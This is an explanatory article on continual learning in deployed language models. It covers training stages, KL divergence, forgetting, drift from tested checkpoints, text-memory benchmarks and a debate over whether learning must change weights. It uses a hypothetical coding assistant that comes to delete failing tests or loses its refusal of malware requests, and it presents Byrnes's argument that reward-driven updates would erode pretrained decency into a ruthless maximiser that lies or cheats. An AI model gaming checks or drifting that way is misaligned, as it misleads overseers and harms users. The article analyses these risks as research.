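# Continual learning during deployment and drift away from a pretrained model's behaviour

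## How language models are trained, frozen and updated

Continual learning, applied to a language model, means persistent updates to the system while people are using it. With most language models, the developer trains the model, tests it and releases it, and the numbers inside the model then stay fixed until the developer ships a replacement. Companies and research groups want models to keep learning after release so that, for example, a coding assistant could get better at a team's code by working on it. Some researchers expect this change to cause problems. A model takes much of its humanlike behaviour from human text early in its training, and they argue that long training on whatever scores well would gradually displace that behaviour.

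### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, equates learning with updating these weights, which is a fair description of everything a developer does to the network before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses a simple running example, a made-up coding assistant called CodeBot.

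CodeBot starts with random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network: books, websites, public code. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training nudges the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher one. A survey of the field by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Static Models*, writes the quantity to minimise as

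$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The way to a low total is to imitate the text, whoever wrote it, and the text includes elegant code, terrible code and people arguing about both. What comes out is the pretrained model. It continues text and does little else. Give it a question about sorting a list and it may well produce a second question, because on a forum page one question often follows another.

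Next, in instruction training, or supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains on those, using nearly the same formula, so that CodeBot answers the question. In character training, which overlaps with instruction training, the developer tries to give the model stable values and manners, often starting from a written statement of them. For instance, CodeBot should admit that a test failed and should decline to write malware.

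The next stage is reinforcement learning. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. A reward is a number that some procedure assigns to an output after it is produced. For CodeBot, the reward could be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, or it could come from a second network that the developer has trained on people's preferences between answers. CodeBot attempts a task many times, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Unlike pretraining and instruction training, reinforcement learning has no target text to copy, so any output that scores well becomes more likely, whether or not a person would ever have written it.

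One standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, restrains each round of this. Chen and colleagues give its central quantity as a ratio,

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is the probability of answer $y$ to request $x$ under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the answer. For a good answer, the credit stops growing once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, an answer that climbs from 10% to 12% earns nothing extra for climbing further in that round. But the next round starts from the new policy, so the restraint applies to the step and not to the whole journey: ten rounds of that size would take the answer from 10% to about 62%. Holding a policy near a fixed starting point takes a separate penalty.

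Training data is on-policy if the model being trained, or a nearly identical one, produced it, and off-policy otherwise. For example, logs from a three-month-old version of CodeBot are off-policy for training today's version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tools company Cursor, warns that off-policy data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

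During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. One company can build on another's checkpoint. For example, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint from Moonshot. When CodeBot looks good enough, the developer picks a checkpoint, tests what it can do and refuses to do, and releases it with its weights fixed.

Developers still worked in this order late in 2026. In November, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, Musk posted that his company had finished pretraining Grok 4.8 and cleaned up its supervised data. The model was in reinforcement learning, its test scores were starting to climb, and he planned to release it to some users that week.

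### New versions, or a model that keeps changing

To replace a frozen model, the developer gathers feedback, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports that the cloud company Vercel puts the half-life of a model among its customers at about six weeks. That figure measures how quickly customers switch models, not how models learn, but it shows how briefly a fixed version can stay in use. While a version is in service, though, it remains the same model that the testers examined.

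Continual learning gives that up. CodeBot's behaviour in month six depends on what happened to it in months one to five. Five parts of such a system can take updates:

- The weights. Training on records of real use changes the network itself.
- The context window, meaning the text in front of the model during a session. A correction at ten o'clock can still guide an edit at noon.
- Memory banks, which are stores outside the network. CodeBot could keep notes on past sessions or a file of the team's conventions, and read them back when they are relevant.
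- The scaffold, the ordinary program that calls the model and determines, for example, when it plans and when it runs the tests.
- The tools. If CodeBot writes a script that reproduces a certain crash, it can keep the script for next time.

People can make these updates, or the system can make them itself. There is no exact length of time that an update has to last. A lesson that stays in the context throughout a three-month project has much of the effect of a permanent one, even if it is lost when the session closes.

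Definitions of "continual learning" vary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights and excludes memory and document retrieval. It argues that a person can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the business AI newsletter Gradient Flow, counts memory, rewritten instructions and weight updates, provided that the system turns its own experience into a lasting improvement. This broader definition fits what companies already sell, but it groups together changes that differ in how easily they can be reversed. An older academic usage, which Chen and colleagues follow, covers training on a sequence of tasks at any stage, so many papers on "continual learning" describe work that a developer does between releases, with no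 live users involved.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Counting changed weights is a poor way to measure a change in behaviour, because a small change in the weights can matter a great deal and a large one hardly at all. The usual measure compares probabilities of outputs. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) takes a new distribution $P$ and an old one $Q$ over the same outcomes:

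$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose that CodeBot either runs the tests or skips them after each edit. The evaluated checkpoint runs them 50% of the time, and after a month of updates CodeBot runs them 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if nothing had changed. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them gives 0.51 nats.

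Now suppose the two outcomes are deleting a failing test and leaving it alone. The old CodeBot deleted the test one time in a thousand, and the new one deletes it half the time. The shift is about 50 percentage points, only a little more than the 40 in the previous example, but the divergence is 2.76 nats, more than seven times as large. KL divergence grows fast when a policy starts doing something the old policy almost never did. This makes it useful as a penalty during training, where developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

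The divergence does not measure whether the change is good or bad. It would also be 0.37 if CodeBot had gone from running the tests half the time to *skipping* them 90% of the time. The divergence also depends on which requests the researcher samples and on how long the answers are, since the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Figures from different experiments may therefore not be comparable.

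### Forgetting

Suppose a network has a single weight, and it does best on task A when the weight is 1 and on task B when it is −1. If the network trains on A and then on B, the weight ends at −1 and the network loses what it learned for A. A real network has billions of weights, and some setting of them probably serves both tasks, but training on B's data alone doesn't steer the weights towards that setting. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when the model trains on new ones. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, Transformer reports, and it persists in large language models. Some evidence suggests that it is worse in larger ones.

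Continual learning involves a trade-off between stability (keeping what the network has learned) and plasticity (learning something new). Freezing CodeBot's weights gives perfect stability and no plasticity. The known remedies fall between these extremes, and each has a drawback. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which requires storing them, and they may include users' private data. A penalty on changes to important weights needs no stored data but restricts what the network can learn. Adding new weights for each task and freezing the old ones protects old skills well, but Chen and colleagues note that it can weaken the transfer of knowledge between tasks.

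Some forgetting is harmless. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, 2025) defines the aim as the highest average reward over an endless run with limited computing power. Under that aim, losing information that never comes up again isn't catastrophic. CodeBot could forget the syntax of a library that everybody has abandoned, for example. Losing behaviours that matter a lot but come up rarely, such as declining to write malware, is a harder problem, because it barely changes the average reward over everyday work unless the reward for those few cases is large.

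### Three things called drift

Drift is accumulated change from a starting point, which discussions of drift often leave out. Drift from the pretrained model is movement away from the behaviour it learned from human text. Developers cause some of this on purpose, for example when they train a CodeBot to answer questions. The fear that reward will displace humanlike behaviour is about this drift going much further. Drift from the tested checkpoint is the difference between the system evaluators examined and the one users have now. It is zero on the day of release and stays zero if the weights, memory and scaffold are fixed. People also use "drift" for a return *towards* the pretrained model, when the effects of later training fade and behaviour learned from human text comes back.

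A deployed model that keeps training can differ from its tested checkpoint because it has moved back towards the pretrained model or because it has moved further away from it. Suppose the pretrained CodeBot declines 5% of requests for malware, the tested checkpoint declines 95%, and the copy in service six months later declines 60%. CodeBot may have partly returned to its pretrained behaviour. It could equally have learned a new behaviour, if users approved of compliance and training on their approval made compliance more likely. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. A researcher would have to check whether the rest of CodeBot's behaviour had also moved closer to the pretrained model, for instance by measuring how far the tested checkpoint and the later copy each diverge from that model in KL divergence.

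The idea that a model would return to its earlier behaviour rests more on argument than on measurement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so learning from use "might gradually overwrite the patterns that made it safe". That's plausible given what researchers know about forgetting, but it is a prediction about a hypothetical system. Even if a model stopped refusing a request, that alone wouldn't show what behaviour had replaced the refusal.

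### Which deployed systems learn from use

As far as outsiders can tell, the big general-purpose chatbots do not update their weights from live conversations. Transformer explained around the start of 2026 that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights, and that Anthropic's Claude recalls things about a user only because the system stores them in a separate database. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave the same account in January, but noted that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

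Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that the company was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). On 27 October Google Research published a post on a "sleep" method, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it has learned into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method as research that may or may not ship, and the knowledge in Google's current models as frozen at a cutoff date.

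Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft claim in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) that the prevailing approach leaves experience from deployment "entirely unexploited". This slightly overstates the case, because developers collect feedback for their next version and some specialised products are exceptions. The clearest exception is Cursor's Composer. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the company turned users' reactions into reward and shipped a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after running a set of tests on each one. About 200 of these cycles would fit into Vercel's six-week half-life. This could be called very fast periodic release, since each checkpoint stays fixed for a few hours, but the weights follow live use closely enough to meet the definition of continual learning. It is less certain whether the process still runs, because the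 March account only covers the period before SpaceX bought Cursor in August and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The startup Trajectory sells other companies a similar platform. A customer connects an open-weight model to its own applications, and the platform automatically retrains the model on data about how well it performs. Inc. Russia lists Harvey (a legal-AI company), Rogo, Decagon and Nvidia among Trajectory's customers, and reports that the founders insist that people keep control of the training.

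Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose core business uses some version of this loop, including some that never update the weights. It reports that stored memories and revised instructions are already spreading because they are inexpensive and easy to inspect or undo, and that a person usually approves each change. Routine weight updates are harder, and Gradient Flow guesses that they will be adopted first in high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits coding well.

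## Whether a deployed model must change its weights to learn

Most products that learn from use today store what they learn as text, and only a few retrain the network. Researchers disagree about whether this is a stopgap. Some think a model with fixed weights can never get good at a job the way a person does, and that developers will eventually have to let the weights change during deployment. Others think notes, longer context windows and a new version every few months will cover nearly everything customers want. This matters for drift because a model that learns only through stored text keeps the weights that testers examined.

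*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, writes both kinds of learning as a single update:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights, $s_n$ for whatever the system keeps outside them, $e_n$ for its latest experience and $U_n$ for the procedure that turns experience into changes. If the weights are fixed, everything the system learns must be stored in $s_n$. Researchers agree that a system can learn something this way, but they disagree about how much.

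### Learning on the job

The best-known complaint about fixed weights comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. He wrote in June 2025 that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work, to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though short, self-contained language tasks are close to ideal work for a language model.

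That score bothered him less than the lack of improvement. His human editors got better over time by noticing small things, such as what the audience liked, what excited him and which steps wasted time. Rewriting a model's instructions produced nothing like the same improvement. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice, which wouldn't work however good the advice became.

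Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he drafts an essay with one, the first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph himself to show the model what he wanted. Its suggestions then get good, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends because nothing saves it. This example is awkward for the view that weights must change, because the model picked up his taste from the context window while its weights stayed the same.

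Patel argues that saving what a model learns as text loses too much. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code already compress a long session into a summary and continue from it. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard for together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects this to be worse outside software, where less of the work is text to begin with.

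Patel therefore thinks that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. After that he expects very rapid progress, because one model could pool what all its copies learn in every job at once. His follow-up, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that if a humanlike learner were close, the labs' current practice of training in skills one by one would make little sense.

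Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agreed with him on the podcast in November 2025, Transformer reports. One section of Patel's interview with Sutskever is headed "SSI's model will learn from deployment". According to *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, a commentary on the interview, Sutskever pictures superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, with an enormous capacity to learn but incomplete knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs continuous updating. They also call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Their claims warrant some caution because they have founded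 a company on that premise.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the gap is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also suspects that something else limits models on most useful tasks. In autonomous software work, for instance, they were failing because they got confused, which better memory wouldn't have fixed. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast chores, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature. The startup Trajectory now sells companies something close to that.

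### Inventing linear algebra one hour at a time

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has a much more demanding standard than podcast production. He is interested in what he calls open-ended continual learning, meaning what humans did between 30,000 BC and today, when they invented new fields, and then further fields that built on those, without outside help. Someone suggested to him that capable adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent anything if they put enough effort into taking notes. He answered with a thought experiment.

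Byrnes thinks that a long line of able people from a century before linear algebra existed would fail to invent the whole subject if each worked on it for only one hour and then left notes for the next. Its ideas, such as matrices, bases, rank, determinants, eigenvectors and dual spaces, depend on one another, and a person needs far more than an hour to become familiar enough with them to add a new one. Each newcomer would spend the hour catching up and leave before contributing anything, however good the notes were and however many people took part.

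In the comparison with a language model, each newcomer is a fresh session and the notes are its text memory. Byrnes holds that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are in its weights, and that they get there by being used correctly many times in the training data. A model can learn from its context that a firm calls its customers "members" because it already knows about customers and members. On his view, it could not become fluent from context alone with fifty new concepts, each defined in terms of the others and none resembling anything in pretraining. A system that relied only on notes to found new sciences would eventually need to hold centuries of such material in its context, and he sees no chance of that working.

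Byrnes doesn't think imitation supplies the missing skill either. If a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who each spent a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, he expects it would learn category theory, along with the usual beginners' mistakes. He doesn't expect it would learn how to make sense of unfamiliar subjects in general, which it would need in a field that nobody has written about.

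His actual position is that language models can't do open-ended continual learning at all. The claim about weights is his fallback: if he is wrong and they can, then the weights would have to keep changing, until nearly all of the training data was material the system had produced itself. (He has a further argument about what would have to steer those updates, and it concerns reward.)

Much of the thought experiment depends on the one-hour limit, and models don't have quite that limit. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 15,000 words in an hour. A context window of a million tokens holds about 600,000 words, or 40 hours of reading, and the model has all of it available at once. Real mathematics also advanced through people who left notes and were then replaced, but they each had decades rather than an hour, and their brains changed as they studied, which is Byrnes's point. The thought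 experiment can't establish whether a model with a textbook in its context reasons as well as a model trained on the textbook, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Notes, documentation and the next version

In August 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports. Both work for a company that sells language models, and the benchmark results from autumn 2026 don't suggest that the problem is solved. Two outside commentators quoted in the same article doubt that a solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any new method, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would transform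 the economy even if they never learned continually.

The most detailed version of this position is HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "Prosaic" means that the approach needs no theoretical breakthrough. In the proposal, a model works on a task and takes in perhaps a dozen novels' worth of information, all within its context. At the end it writes a set of short memories that will appear in every future session, such as "this company prefers German". It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which stays on disk until it is needed.

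HunterJay estimates how long the memories would last, using numbers he admits he made up. If a model has a context window of a million tokens and half is reserved for the task in hand, 500,000 tokens remain for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. If the model can manage with 1,000 new tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. Before it runs out, the developer releases a better version, which inherits the notes, compresses them and carries on. The developer's ordinary training makes the model more intelligent, and the notes hold what is specific to one workplace. In this scheme, the developer changes the weights between releases, while the copy that answers a company's phones keeps its weights fixed.

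HunterJay grants that learning through notes only partly works so far, and says this is because good notes are hard to write. The model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, then predict how that copy will respond to a given sentence. Models also misuse notes. He reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would bring up a stored remark about apples in unrelated conversations.

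He proposes training the skill directly, though he hadn't tested the idea. After a task, the model writes notes, and new copies use them to attempt further tasks. The reward depends on how well all of them do, with a penalty for length. He guesses that 89% of the further tasks should be similar to the original, 10% should be unrelated so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes, and 1% should repeat the original task.

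The short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that if Anthropic trained a model every month on successful Claude Code sessions, the model's general picture of the world would improve, but it wouldn't gain a record of its own situation, such as what it tried on Tuesday and why that failed. This objection is sound against frequent releases alone. It is weaker against HunterJay's scheme, which combines them with notes that are supposed to hold that record, but the scheme's answer to the objection then depends entirely on the quality of the notes.

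Storing what a model learns as text has practical advantages, however much a model can ultimately learn that way. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), a post from a company that builds agents with this kind of memory, points out that people can read learned text, compare two versions of it, roll it back, delete parts of it and move it to another company's model. If a coding assistant picks up a bad habit from its notes, somebody can find the sentence responsible. Letta suggests training mature notes into the weights later, for efficiency.

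These advantages shrink as the notes grow. The 500,000 tokens in HunterJay's example come to about 300,000 words for a single deployment, or 20 hours of reading for whoever has to check them. He also warns that his training scheme could push models towards dense notes that people find hard to follow. Letta itself observes that two copies of one model with different contexts can act like different agents, so a system can drift from its tested checkpoint through text alone. A person still has a better chance of seeing how that drift happened than if the weights had changed.

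### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

Notes usually record facts and advice. Prompt optimisation is an attempt to get the effect of reinforcement learning in the same form. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) proposed it as a way to change a model's policy without touching its weights. Applied to a coding assistant, it would go like this:

1. The assistant attempts a large batch of tasks under its current system prompt, the standing instructions that it reads before every request.
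2. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, exactly as it would in reinforcement learning.
3. Ordinary training would now adjust the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Here, a second language model, the optimiser, reads the tasks, the attempts and the rewards.
4. The optimiser proposes a new system prompt that it expects to earn more reward on those tasks.
5. The assistant goes back to work under the new prompt, and the cycle can repeat.

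When an assistant learns through changes to its prompt, whatever it has learned is written there in plain language. If the high-scoring attempts ran the tests before every commit, the new prompt might contain an instruction to do that. If they deleted failing tests, the prompt would have to convey this somehow, and a reviewer could remove the line. Weight training could make the assistant more likely to delete failing tests without anybody writing that down.

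Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the method doesn't match the performance of reinforcement learning on the weights, and that it may be impractical to fit every useful strategy into one prompt. The size of this shortfall probably depends on the task, since the title of the paper on GEPA, a related method, claims that prompt evolution "can outperform reinforcement learning". Letta regards GEPA and similar methods as good at finding a strong prompt for a single task, but insufficient for learning that continues for months and across model upgrades. As a compromise, researchers have suggested making the updates that matter most for safety through the prompt and the rest through weight training.

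### What benchmarks of text memory have found

An agent's high score in its tenth week doesn't show that it has learned, because it may have scored just as well in its first. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system both with and without its accumulated experience. The tasks cover software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, epidemiology, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. For example, electronics prices are in cents and all other prices are in dollars. The agent may use up to 15 exploratory queries per question and is rewarded more for using fewer. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned no longer applies.

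The measure of learning is the normalised gain,

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}$$

where $\bar r^{\,\text{sf}}$ is the average reward with experience, $\bar r^{\,\text{sl}}$ the average without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible. A system that gets 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has closed a quarter of the distance, for a gain of 25%. That is about what the best system managed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with nothing more than its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%.

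Three of the models appeared both with plain history and with some other way of managing it. Their gains, in per cent with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | Full history in context | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | Claude Code 23.9 ± 5.7; notepad 18.2 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | Mem0 20.2 ± 5.9; Codex 14.6; ACE 8.6 ± 2.5; notepad 7.8 ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | notepad 9.4 ± 3.0 |

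Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and the notepad is a page that the model edits itself. Elaborate memory didn't reliably help, and ACE was the most expensive system of all at $62.80 a run. But Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history beats the dedicated memory systems is a bit too strong. Mem0 tied with plain history on GPT-5.4, and the notepad came out ahead on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with overlapping intervals.

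Results also varied widely across tasks. Agents clearly learned in sales forecasting and spectrum monitoring, but the leading system gained hardly anything in epidemiology, poker or work on a codebase. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and stick to it even after feedback showed the answers were wrong.

More recent models look better on a different test, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 20 new text games whose hidden rules a model couldn't have met in pretraining. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times with their weights fixed. When Claude Opus 5 carried nothing over between attempts, its score fell by 5.1 points from the early attempts to the late ones. The score rose by 11.4 points when the model had complete records of its earlier attempts, and by 21.3 when it worked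 in OpenCode, a coding program that lets the model decide when to look back or run a calculation. So text memory does produce real learning of unfamiliar rules, at least in small games.

Li and colleagues report that the top human players still reached higher peak scores than any agent. This is true of the best player, whose average peak was 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra, but the top three players together averaged 79.1, slightly less than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also had a higher average over all its attempts than the best human, 61.0 against 53.5, though the best human improved faster from one attempt to the next than any agent.

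Their results also bear on Patel's worry about summaries. With Kimi K3, keeping complete records worked as well as or better than every method that summarised experience as lessons. In a game about making gems, after one combination failed, a summarising method running on Opus 5 wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Overall, though, two of the summarising methods averaged higher scores than complete records on Opus 5. Stronger models may write better summaries, as HunterJay would predict, but results from two models are weak evidence for that.

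*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, an engineer's agent reviews bug fixes for a chip, tests them, adapts them and writes the notice to customers. The agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist averaging 27 items before it can see the next assignment. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 42.17% of the 600 assignments. When given feedback and a second try after a failure, it completed 47.67%, and it finished 28 of the 120 series.

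A low score could reflect poor learning or just hard assignments, so these scores don't really show how hard sustained learning is, although the benchmark's creators present them as a sign of it. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish about 24% of the series, and Opus 5 finished 23%. The creators themselves note that measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would take a matched run in which the agent's memory is wiped before each assignment.

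### Results that would decide between the positions

None of these three benchmarks compares text memory with weight updates. Asawa and colleagues didn't evaluate methods that change the weights, and the other two benchmarks kept all weights fixed. The gains therefore show that current text memory leaves a lot of room for improvement, but they don't show that weight updates would achieve that improvement.

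The missing experiment for ordinary jobs would put three copies of one model through the same six months of work at a company and compare them with a new human employee. The first copy's memory would be wiped every day, the second would keep notes, and the third would be trained on the same records that the second has, with a similar computing budget. Patel uses six months in his own example of a video editor who has come to understand his channel. If the copy with notes kept pace with the employee, Patel would be wrong about the limits of text. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the retrained copy kept improving, he would look right. If both levelled off, the problem would be something else, perhaps the models' poor judgement of their own work, as Greenblatt suggests.

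Even a clear win for notes in that experiment would not refute Byrnes's argument, which is about concepts that no existing text contains. Most of what a new employee learns is particular facts, preferences and procedures, built from concepts already in the pretraining text. Notes could easily be enough to run an accounts department but not to found a new science. HunterJay claims only that notes can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes", and he expects gains in intelligence to come from the next model.

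*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) presents a benchmark that comes somewhat closer to the harder case. Each task is a complete machine-learning research project in which the agent forms a hypothesis, writes and runs code, and picks a final solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures how the agent's earlier projects change its starting point, what it explores and its final results. But pretraining text covers machine learning thoroughly, so success on this benchmark wouldn't refute Byrnes.

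A proper test needs a model that has not been trained on the field. Some researchers build "vintage" models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. One could give such a model a linear algebra textbook in its context, train a second copy on the same textbook, and test both on problems that combine more and more of the new concepts. Byrnes's view implies that the first copy would fall further behind as the number of concepts grew. If it kept pace, that would be strong evidence against his claim that fluency has to come from the weights. The full thought experiment, in which a model has to invent the subject from scratch over a chain of sessions, would be harder to interpret. Old text is scarce, so a vintage model may well be weak, and it could fail to invent linear algebra because, like most people, it lacks the ability, rather than because its weights are fixed.

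## The argument that reward would come to dominate the pretrained model

Byrnes thinks that a language model which kept inventing new fields would gradually lose the decency it learned from human text. He makes the case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post from February 2026, and in his replies to the comments under it. ASI is artificial superintelligence, and by "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat or steal whenever it serves the system's own ends, with no concern for who gets hurt. The argument comes in pieces over several replies, but it amounts to five premises:

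1. Open-ended continual learning requires weight updates that never stop.
2. Nobody has written about a field that nobody has invented, so human text can't supply the data for those updates.
3. Something else must therefore determine which new ideas go into the weights. If the system keeps whatever seems right to it, errors build on errors. It needs a ground truth, meaning a check that doesn't depend on its own opinion.
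4. A ground truth used in this way amounts to an objective, and training strengthens whatever satisfies it.
5. Over time, these updates approach 100% of the training data. In Byrnes's words, "all the niceness of pretraining gets diluted away", and what remains is a ruthless maximiser of the objective.

He pictures millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, until they have made as much progress as humanity has. By then nearly everything in the weights would have come from inside the box.

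Byrnes doesn't predict that this will happen to language models, because he doubts that they can learn this way. He expects superintelligence to come from a different design, a "brain-like" system that plans and learns from reward throughout, and to be ruthless too unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He aims the dilution argument at people who think language models will become superintelligent. A chatbot that stayed polite through a year of updates therefore wouldn't refute him.

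### Prediction, imitation and consequences

A system that founds a new science can't be choosing its actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds the ones that work. Byrnes sees only two explanations that matter here. In imitation, the system predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. In what he calls consequentialism, the system has preferences about how things turn out and searches for actions that bring those outcomes about. (He means a way of choosing actions, not the moral theory.)

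On his account, today's models behave decently because nearly all of their ability comes from imitation in pretraining, and most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he calls imitation "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because a model's prediction of the next word directly becomes the word it writes. This doesn't happen in brains, since predicting what a friend will say involves hearing, while saying it oneself involves moving the larynx. Cohen and Hutter (2025) support the reassuring part of this account in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction and reject all six.

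One commenter objected that people constantly learn from surprises, which is neither imitation nor obviously dangerous. Byrnes replied that this is learning about what is true. A forecaster can learn from events that a forecast was wrong, whatever they wanted to happen, but not which action they should have taken. Suppose a system in a new field can perfectly predict the results of two experiments, one of which is faster but poisons a river. Those predictions don't settle which experiment to run. The system could do what a person would do in a familiar field, but Byrnes argues that in a new one it has nobody to imitate, so it can only choose based on a preference about outcomes.

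The distinction is sound, but "nobody to imitate" is too strong, because a new field can still involve familiar choices. Someone who has never heard of gene editing still knows that faking a gene-editing result is wrong, and a model could generalise from human text in the same way. Prediction alone doesn't determine what the model would choose, but habits from pretraining could still constrain the choice for as long as they last.

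### Where the updates would come from

If notes could hold whole new sciences, the pretrained weights would never need to change, and the argument's first premise would fail. Byrnes uses his linear algebra thought experiment to argue that notes can't do this. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, his March 2026 follow-up, he adds a technical reason. For each token it writes, a transformer (the standard design for language models) passes its text through a fixed number of layers. Some concepts only make sense after others, and Byrnes argues that a long chain of them needs more steps than there are layers. A commenter answered that the model can add steps by writing itself a good explanation and reading that from then on. Byrnes thinks the explanation would just be another page of a textbook the model can't follow, though he notes that nobody has run the experiment.

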